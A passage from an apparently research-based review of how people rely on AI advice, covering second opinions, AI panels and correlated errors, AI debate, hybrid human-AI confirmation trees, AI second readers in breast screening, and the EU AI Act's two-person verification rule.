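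Policy questions rarely have an agreed right answer, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often a model would argue people out of a correct diagnosis. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, a chatbot that argued confidently for wrong answers lowered accuracy, even though people could ignore it. People may be more resistant to a devil's advocate because they know it has been told to object. In a group, other members can also rebut its arguments.

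The AI's advantage over the debaters seemed to come from supplying more information faster. It averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The advocates in the 2024 experiment already had to be brief. A length limit could stop a newer model from overwhelming a group with arguments, but the model would still be as persuasive as a trained debater, and it would have no more reason to object to wrong AI advice than to right advice.

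Anyone using such an advocate can check whether it does more good than harm by recording people's answers before and after its input on cases with known answers. Counting switches from wrong to right and from right to wrong would give direct estimates of the benefit and the harm. The 2024 experiment collected initial predictions, but its measures of reliance compared only the final decisions with the AI's.

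Chiang and colleagues suggest giving the advocate more information, such as what the AI's training data contained. The advocate could then concentrate on cases where the AI is likely to fail. If it also stayed silent when it found nothing wrong, an objection would become evidence of a mistake, but the advocate would then be giving a second opinion instead of playing devil's advocate.

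## Second opinions, panels of AIs and debates between AIs

Unlike a devil's advocate, a second adviser who judges the case independently is free to agree with the AI, so a disagreement can be evidence of a mistake. The strength of the evidence depends on how accurate the adviser is and how often the adviser and the AI make the same mistakes.

### A second opinion beside the AI's recommendation

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had crowd workers judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave its answer on every review and was right on 15 (75%). Some participants also saw the answer of a "peer", another crowd worker who had judged the reviews without seeing the AI's answers. The researchers picked three peers who agreed with the AI most often, three who agreed about half the time and three who agreed least often.

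The last three columns below follow from the peers' agreement rates when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Peers | Agreed with the AI | Peers' own accuracy | AI right when the peer agreed | AI right when the peer disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 77% | 72% | 80% | 57% |
| Medium agreement | 50% | 52% | 77% | 73% |
| Low agreement | 30% | 42% | 78% | 74% |

Only the high-agreement peers gave useful opinions. The low-agreement peers were less accurate than random guessing, and the AI was almost as likely to be right when they disagreed with it as when they agreed. Even when a high-agreement peer disagreed, the AI was more likely to be right than wrong, so a participant with no opinion of their own about the review should have kept following the AI.

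In the first experiment, with 428 people, a second opinion always appeared next to the AI's answer. Second opinions from high-agreement peers cut overreliance by 12 points and raised underreliance by 6. By the break-even rule, these changes improve accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 66% of the time. For the AI in this experiment, the rule implies a loss of one to two points in accuracy, and Lu and colleagues found no reliable change.

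The worst peers had the most influence. Judging from the published effect sizes, low-agreement peers cut overreliance by roughly 20 points and raised underreliance by roughly 10. The peers gave no reasons for their answers, so participants could see how often a peer disagreed but had little basis for judging how good the peer was. Compared with seeing no second opinion, seeing a peer disagree lowered the odds of following the AI by 61% to 70% when the AI was right and by 62% to 75% when it was wrong.

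People who saw a peer agree with the AI's wrong answer followed that answer less often than people who saw no peer. Seeing some disagreements may have lowered their trust in the AI on every review, which would also explain why both kinds of reliance fell.

A second experiment, with 516 people, reused the peers' answers but told some participants that the answers came from another AI. Labeling them this way made no reliable difference. Two of the four groups that saw second opinions were reliably less accurate than the group that saw none. Because people had written all the opinions, the experiment tested only the effect of the label, and a real second AI might have made more of the first one's mistakes.

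### Second opinions on request

Much of the harm in these experiments came from peers who disagreed when the AI was right. In a third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues gave some participants a button that revealed a peer's answer, hoping they would press it mainly when the AI was wrong. Fewer than four in ten of those participants ever pressed it.

The 31 people who asked a high-agreement peer at least once followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people the researchers matched them with, who had no button for asking. The two groups' accuracy, 73% and 69%, implies that underreliance was about 20% in both. This is the best result in the three experiments because overreliance fell with no visible rise in underreliance, but it comes from 31 people who chose to ask, and the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. They also asked almost as often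 on reviews the AI got right (47%) as on those it got wrong (51%). Among the 44 people who asked low-agreement peers, overreliance fell and underreliance rose, as before.

Among everyone who had the button, overreliance was not reliably lower than among people without it, and underreliance was reliably higher. With high-agreement peers, their answers are unlikely to explain the increase, because two thirds of participants never looked at one, and those who did showed no more underreliance than the participants matched to them. The groups may have differed by chance, which is also a reason to be cautious about the favourable result.

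### Panels of one, three and five AIs

Asking several AIs is much cheaper than finding a competent colleague for every decision. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested whether consulting several AIs helps. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each 50 cases from one of three tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again.

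Participants first answered alone and were right 64% of the time. They then read the predictions of one, three or five AIs, each with a short explanation, and gave a final answer. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple model that classifies a case by applying a series of rules, and was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%).

People were more accurate with three AIs than with one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Predictions of reoffending did not reliably improve. Five AIs gave no reliable gain over one on any task, although the dating result came close. These results don't establish that five AIs are worse than three, so the paper's suggestion of an optimal panel size goes beyond its data.

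How the AIs' votes split had larger effects. The table covers people who saw three AIs and whose first answer differed from the majority's. The "moved" columns show relative AI reliance, and the "kept" columns show relative self-reliance. Both measures count the majority's answer as the advice.

| Task | Moved to a right majority: all three agree | Moved to a right majority: one dissents | Kept a right answer: all three agree | Kept a right answer: one dissents |
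|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When all three AIs were wrong about someone's income, people gave up a right answer about four times in five. A single dissenting AI made people 33 to 39 points more likely to resist a wrong majority, depending on the task, but also 22 to 44 points less likely to accept a right one.

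Relying more on a unanimous panel is partly sensible. If each AI is right with probability *p* and they make their mistakes independently, the odds that the majority is right depend only on its margin, the number of votes for it minus the number against:

odds that the majority is right = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^margin

If each AI on a panel is right 70% of the time, a 3–0 vote is right 93% of the time and a 5–0 vote 99% of the time. A vote with a margin of one, such as 2–1 or 3–2, is right 70% of the time, the same as a single AI.

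People gave a 3–2 majority less weight than that. When they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 30% of the time on income, 21% on reoffending and 28% on dating, compared with 54%, 33% and 43% when they disagreed with a single AI. Accuracy did not reliably improve after a 3–2 split in any task, and confidence fell in two of them. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that wide disagreement confused people, and some participants wrote that it had. However, close votes probably marked harder cases, where the majority was less likely to be right, so some of the extra caution may have been justified.

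It is less clear whether unanimity created social pressure. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the pressure they felt from the AIs between 1.1 and 1.6 on average, regardless of the number of AIs. Many seem instead to have treated agreement among the AIs as evidence that the answer was correct. One wrote that when the AIs repeatedly contradicted them, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it".

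Making the AIs seem human also had no reliable effect on accuracy or reliance. Of the 348 participants, 88 saw three AIs with names, photographs of faces and a conversational style, while the comparison group saw three plain AIs.

### Why agreement among AIs is weak evidence

The odds above assume independent mistakes, but AI models tend to make the same ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then:

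both accept = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ* × √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept only 0.5% when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.25, roughly what Gorbett and colleagues found between the written answers of the models they tested, both accept 2.1%, about four times as many. In the worst case, the better model errs only where the weaker one does too, so both accept 5% and the weaker model catches none of the better model's errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

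Choosing models from different developers helps less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them with different architectures. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but left the number of shared errors almost unchanged. Using a less similar model does not help if it also makes more mistakes.

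Adding more models runs into a limit. For *k* advisers with an average error correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on judging whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same quality. However, the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

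A majority vote can do worse than the best model in the panel, as happened on two of Kohli's three main datasets. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. On questions they got wrong, the models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A user looking at a unanimous panel can't tell whether the AIs agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls it correlation neglect when people treat overlapping sources as independent and so take their agreement as corroboration. Someone who treats Kohli's nine models as independent would expect a unanimous answer to be wrong once in 10,000 cases, but it is wrong about once in 11.

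Truly independent advisers would bring a different problem, because they could often disagree even when most of them are right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often users would see a divided panel, with at least two votes on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but the panel is divided in 61% of cases. If people react to disagreement as they did in the film-review experiments, they would often reject a majority that was almost certainly right.

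Showing only the majority's answer would avoid this, but it would also hide how close the vote was. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time overall but only about 85% of the time after an 8–6 vote. A user who knew the vote was close would have good reason to check that case more carefully.

### Two AIs arguing for opposite answers

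When advisers disagree, the user still has to work out which is right, and seeing both answers may not be enough. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about what the AI achieved alone. It rose 17 points on questions the AI got right but only 5 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

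In the usual debate protocol, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers over about three rounds, each replying to the other's earlier arguments, and a human judge then picks an answer. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 for supervising AIs that know more than the people in charge of them. The researchers assign the positions, as with a devil's advocate, so the judge can learn only from the arguments. Debate can therefore work only if the true answer is easier to defend than the false one.

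Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. The table shows human judges' accuracy before and after each procedure.

| Task | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a hidden story (2024) | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Claims about COVID-19 (2025) | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Little-known science and technology (2026) | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

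The 2024 result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not see, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The 60% is the accuracy of judges who saw only the question and the two possible answers. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters, who faced equally persuasive opponents, made the judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants, who had no opponent, made them less accurate.

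*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate about COVID-19, a subject on which the judges already had opinions. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views and half were sceptics. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources, which it cited, and the judges could question it. Debate improved the judges' accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy lowered accuracy by seven points among people with mainstream views and raised it by five among sceptics.

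In the consultancy sessions, a single wrong adviser often misled judges. When a judge's first answer was right and the consultant argued against it, the judge ended up with the right answer only 49% of the time. Across all sessions, judges accepted 63% of the wrong answers that consultants argued for (overreliance) and rejected 16% of the right ones (underreliance).

These rates also show that consultancy is an unusually weak alternative to debate. Real AI systems recommend the answer they rate as most likely, and many are right far more than half the time. If people treated such an adviser as they treated the consultants, their accuracy would be 0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*), where *p* is the AI's accuracy. That would exceed the 70% they achieved with debate if the AI were right more than about 70% of the time, and would reach 79% if it were right 90% of the time. This is an extrapolation, and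 a more accurate AI might also be a better debater. But judges in a debate lose valuable information, because they never learn which answer the AI would have recommended. Debate is also slow, taking about 11 minutes per claim in this experiment.

The newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debate, a statistically significant increase. But with two possible answers and about 90 judges, 58% is not reliably better than guessing, and a rough calculation suggests that debate's final nine-point lead over consultancy could easily be due to chance.

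Carro and colleagues found that taking the majority of separate verdicts on a debate raised accuracy from 43% to 62.5%, and that giving more confident judges more weight raised it from 46% to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judges were that confident. Weaker AI models had mixed results as judges, and some became less accurate after reading the debate.

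### What debate needs in order to help

Debate has worked best when the debaters could show the judge evidence the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only to such settings. Without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported that answer, and a judge who had never seen the story could not detect this. The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment also had sources to cite. Those in the 2026 experiment had no hidden text to quote from, and their judges were much less accurate at the end.

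The debaters also need to know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues report that in earlier experiments without that extra knowledge, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate outperformed consultancy by bringing out evidence from hidden passages, and that its advantage was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic.

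Finally, the side with the right answer has to argue well. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges had got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations. Better models should make this mistake less often, but they would still be limited by the evidence available. Two AIs debating whether a defendant will reoffend would have only the few facts about the person that the judge can already see, and no passage they could quote to settle the question.

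## Separate human and AI judgements, with a second person when they disagree

Panels and debates still leave someone to read the AIs' answers and decide which to believe. An organisation can remove that step by collecting human and AI judgements separately and combining them by a fixed rule. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested one such rule, the hybrid confirmation tree:

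1. A person and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

The first person never revises their answer, as they could in an answer-first workflow, and the two people never confer, as they would in a group. When a question has two possible answers, the AI's answer therefore stands unless both people reject it.

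The tree was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, but it did not reduce overreliance. It accepted more of the AI's wrong answers than ordinary advice did, and made up for this by accepting more of the right ones.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right in three situations:

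| Situation | Probability | If *h* = 0.70 and *a* = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| First person and AI both right | *ha* | 56.0% |
| First person right, AI wrong, second person right | *h*(1 − *a*)*h* | 9.8% |
| First person wrong, AI right, second person right | (1 − *h*)*ah* | 16.8% |

Adding these gives:

accuracy = *ha* + (*h* + *a* − 2*ha*)*h*

In the example, the tree's accuracy is 82.6%, higher than either the person's or the AI's. The expression in brackets is the share of cases in which the first person and the AI disagree, here 38%, so the tree uses an average of 1.38 human judgements per case. A majority vote of three such people would be right only 78.4% of the time, and would use an average of 2.42 judgements per case even if the third person voted only when the first two disagreed.

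The same rule gives the two rates used throughout. A wrong AI answer is accepted unless both people are right, so overreliance is 1 − *h*². A right AI answer is rejected only if both people are wrong, so underreliance is (1 − *h*)². With *h* = 0.70, these are 51% and 9%. One person working without advice would match 30% of the AI's wrong answers and contradict 30% of its right ones. The tree therefore raises overreliance by 21 points and lowers underreliance by 21 points, which makes it more accurate than one person alone whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

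### When the AI is better than the people

The same formula shows where the tree stops being useful.

| Each person's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Human judgements per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 1.32 |
| 70% | 80% | 82.6% | 1.38 |
| 70% | 90% | 86.8% | 1.34 |
| 70% | 99% | 90.6% | 1.30 |
| 60% | 90% | 79.2% | 1.42 |

In the last row, the tree is almost 11 points worse than the AI alone. Two people who are each right 60% of the time will often agree on a wrong answer, and when they do, they overrule an AI that is usually right. The tree beats the AI only if:

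*a* / (1 − *a*) < (*h* / (1 − *h*))²

For people to improve on the AI, the odds that it is right must be lower than the square of the odds that one person is right. If each person is right 60% of the time, the AI must be right less than 69% of the time. For people who are right 70% or 80% of the time, the limits are 84% and 94%. Even with a perfect AI, the tree's accuracy cannot exceed 91% when *h* = 0.70, because both people are wrong in 9% of cases.

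As AI systems overtake people on more tasks, fewer tasks will fall within these limits. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, covers skin cancer, deepfake videos, rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The tree was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than the people. When the AI is more accurate than the tree, the main case for the tree is accountability, because at least one person has independently reached each final answer and can take responsibility for it. An organisation that values this should work out how much accuracy it is giving up.

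The tree can give up less accuracy if the second person is an expert. If the first person is right 70% of the time, and the AI and the expert are each right 90% of the time, the tree's accuracy is 93.6%. The expert would judge only the cases where the first person and the AI disagree, which are about a third of the total.

### Ten comparisons with ordinary AI advice

Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure using data from earlier experiments, in which people had made over 41,000 judgements with and without AI advice. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it alone and applied the rule to the pair's answers and the AI's. They then compared the accuracy of the results with that of people who had seen the AI's advice.

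| Task | AI's accuracy | Tree's gain over advice, in points (95% interval) | Human judgements per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, genuine or fake | 87% | 6.7 (3.0 to 10.3) | 1.49 |
| Rearrest | 67% | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 1.38 |
| Skin lesions, 24 images | 83% | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 1.35 |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 1.42 |
| Skin lesions, 196 images | 80% | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 1.33 |
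| News headlines, true or false | 52% | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 1.48 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 1.20 |
| Book reviews, positive or negative | 84% | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 1.22 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 1.25 |
| Beer reviews, positive or negative | 84% | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 1.30 |

The tree did better in all ten estimates, and six of the intervals exclude zero. The pooled gain in accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points. The tree needed an average of 34 extra human judgements per hundred cases, or between seven and eight for each additional right answer. The advised people were given no extra judgements, so the comparison can't show whether a second advised person would have helped as much.

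The tree does less well against advice with explanations. Berger and colleagues count it as more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, but in three of those 11, people saw only highlighted words or example reviews, not the AI's answer. That leaves 13 comparisons in which people saw both an answer and some further information. The interval excludes zero in the tree's favour in one of these, for skin lesions, and in favour of advice in two, both for hotel reviews. In one of the two, telling people how accurate the AI was beat the tree by six points. People working alone could barely tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones (51%), so a second person's judgement was little better than a guess, and the advised people did better by deferring to an AI that was right 87% of the time.

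The second person's skill mattered in the other datasets too. In the experiments where the same people worked with and without AI, Berger and colleagues sorted them into thirds by their accuracy when working alone. Weak performers gained 17 points over ordinary advice when a strong performer settled their disagreements with the AI. When another weak performer settled the disagreements, they did about a point worse than with ordinary advice.

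### Underreliance as the larger loss

Ordinary advice seems to have done worse because people usually kept their own wrong answers when the AI was right. Berger and colleagues found that the AI disagreed with people's own answers and was right in 21% of all cases, but people switched to its answer in only 34% of these. The AI disagreed and was wrong in 13% of all cases, and people kept their own right answer in 80% of these.

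Out of every hundred cases, people missed about 14 good corrections and accepted fewer than three bad ones. By this count, they lost roughly five times as many right answers to underreliance as to overreliance.

The plain rates, about 55% for overreliance and 18% for underreliance, give the opposite impression because they include mistakes that people had already made on their own. These were about ten of every 13 cases in which people ended up making the same mistake as the AI.

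To separate two possible failings, Berger and colleagues borrowed a pair of measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Let *H* be the share of right disagreeing advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong disagreeing advice they accept. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Then:

discrimination = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

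bias = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Discrimination is zero if people can't tell good advice from bad, and a positive bias means they tend to reject advice whatever its quality. The average figures above (*H* = 34%, *F* = 20%) give a discrimination of about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6. With discrimination that low, someone shown one good and one bad correction would identify the good one only about 62% of the time. Berger and colleagues conclude that people discriminate poorly and rely on advice too little.

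The second conclusion may apply mainly to people who have already made up their minds. In six of the ten datasets, people judged the same cases alone before judging them with advice, and in three of those six they did so immediately before. The radiologists in the answer-first experiment were just as reluctant to revise their answers. In the other four datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people changed their answers. They counted some implausible values as zero, which may have made people seem less willing to change their answers than they were.

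The tree doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to change their answer. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Compared with ordinary advice, the tree raised the share of right answers by 10.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. By the break-even rule, the tree gives more right answers than ordinary advice if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time.

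By a rough calculation from these averages, people alone were right about 69% of the time and the tree about 77%. The AI's average accuracy was also 77%, so across the ten datasets, the tree did about as well as accepting every AI recommendation.

### Shared errors

If errors were independent, the second person would reject a wrong AI answer as often as people are right in general. The actual rate is much lower, at 47%, because people and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong. For example, a blurred image of an unusual mole is hard for the AI and both dermatologists.

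In their companion paper, Berger and colleagues model this by letting the AI and the second person each copy the first person's answer some of the time and judge independently otherwise. They set how often each copies to produce a given value of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two judges agree no more often than their accuracies would predict and 1 when they always agree. With *h* = 0.70, *a* = 0.80 and a moderate overlap in errors (a kappa of 0.3 between the first person and each of the other two), the tree's accuracy falls from 82.6%, slightly above the AI's 80%, to 77.2%, slightly below it.

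Shared errors also harm all-human procedures, often more. In five of the six datasets in the companion paper, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's, so the AI contributed a more independent view than another person would have. The tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2 to 10 points, with 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. A hospital that already pays two doctors to read every scan has more to gain from the tree than one choosing between the tree and the AI alone.

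### Breast screening with an AI as second reader

British breast screening works much like the tree. Two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, an arbitration panel decides. Earlier research, including *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, reused old decisions to simulate replacing the second reader with an AI. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) instead had 22 readers work in pairs to arbitrate past cases from the records of 45,602 women. Unlike the second person in the tree, these readers saw the AI's marks and the first reader's opinion.

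The AI version found 49.2% of cancers, against 48.0% with two human readers. Both rates are low because the total includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The AI version also correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, against 96.5% with two human readers. Human screening reads fell by 46%. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% of cases. If arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary read, total reading time there still fell by 36%.

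The arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms (74%), but also 93 of its correct recalls. The original screening had missed 80 of those 93 cancers, which were found later through symptoms or at the next screening round. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI between them had flagged 32% of the cancers that later caused symptoms between screenings, twice as many as two human readers had. After arbitration, only 9% were still flagged, compared with 6% when both readers were human.

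Some of the advice the panels rejected was wrong. In 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose location was known, the AI had marked entirely the wrong place, so an arbitrator who dismissed the mark had read that part of the image correctly. The panels removed about 25 false alarms for each cancer they missed. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a delayed diagnosis is than an unnecessary recall.

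Showing people the earlier verdict can also make them miss its errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms that either an AI or a colleague had already marked. The radiologists corrected 19% of the first reader's errors when they knew whether it was an AI or a colleague, and 14% when they did not. For first reads of equal correctness, the odds of a right final decision were about twice as high after the AI as after a colleague. The radiologists may have scrutinised the AI more closely, but its errors may also have been easier to spot. Many were marks on harmless calcium deposits, and radiologists dismissed 63% of the marks on larger deposits, compared with 21% of those on benign masses.

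### Whether second checkers still check

Skitka suggested that social loafing might explain why cockpit crews caught no more errors than solo pilots, and later experiments measured effort directly. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared responsibility for checking an automated process made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of its failures. Pairs did no better than one person, even when both partners' findings were combined. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked as much as people working alone, and pairs did better.

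Those pairs worked at the same time. In the tree, one person works after the other, so what the second person can see matters a great deal. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search for a rare letter E in grainy images designed to resemble mammograms. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

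In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. Working in a team did not measurably reduce the time each person spent or the area they searched, but with about 20 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest drop. People working alone found 40% of the targets and teams found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two independent searchers. Teams also raised more false alarms over 320 images, 3.0 compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

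In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw the first inspectors' marks and spent significantly less time searching. They found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, and teams still outperformed individuals. In an earlier pair of experiments that Cymek describes, on quality control in a simulated chemical plant, second checkers who saw the first result also checked much less, and they did detect fewer defects. Those who did not see it worked as hard as people working alone.

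Cymek also describes a document-checking study in which second checkers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one. Pinker reports in *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* that people who inspected items after a robot found about 20% fewer defects. People may therefore loaf most when they check after a very accurate AI.

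The tree gives some protection, since nobody sees an earlier answer and the second person knows the case is in dispute. But the first person knows that an AI is also judging every case. If that knowledge lowered the first person's accuracy from 70% to 60%, the tree's accuracy in the worked example would fall from 82.6% to 78.8%, below the AI's 80%. The experiments with hidden results suggest this need not happen, though their participants believed their partner was human.

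### The European Union's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act requires double-checking for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that matches faces on camera to a database. Under Article 14(5), as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. According to the Act's explanatory notes, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of them may be the person operating the system, and they may work for different organisations.

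This rule is stricter than the tree because a single objection blocks the match, whereas the tree needs only one person to agree with the AI. Suppose each verifier performs like the people in the face-matching experiment who saw the AI's verdict beside the photographs, accepting 28% of wrong verdicts and rejecting 6% of right ones. Two such verifiers working independently would let through about 8% of wrong matches and block about 12% of right ones. That trade-off makes sense where a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest. If the second verifier merely endorses the first one's conclusion, the figures stay at 28% and 6%. The article requires separate verification but does not expressly forbid showing the second verifier the first one's decision, an arrangement that led to loafing in Cymek's experiments.

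The rule also has a wide exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The rule is also not in force yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists 2 August 2026 as the original start date for these obligations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then generally fall under the rule only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.
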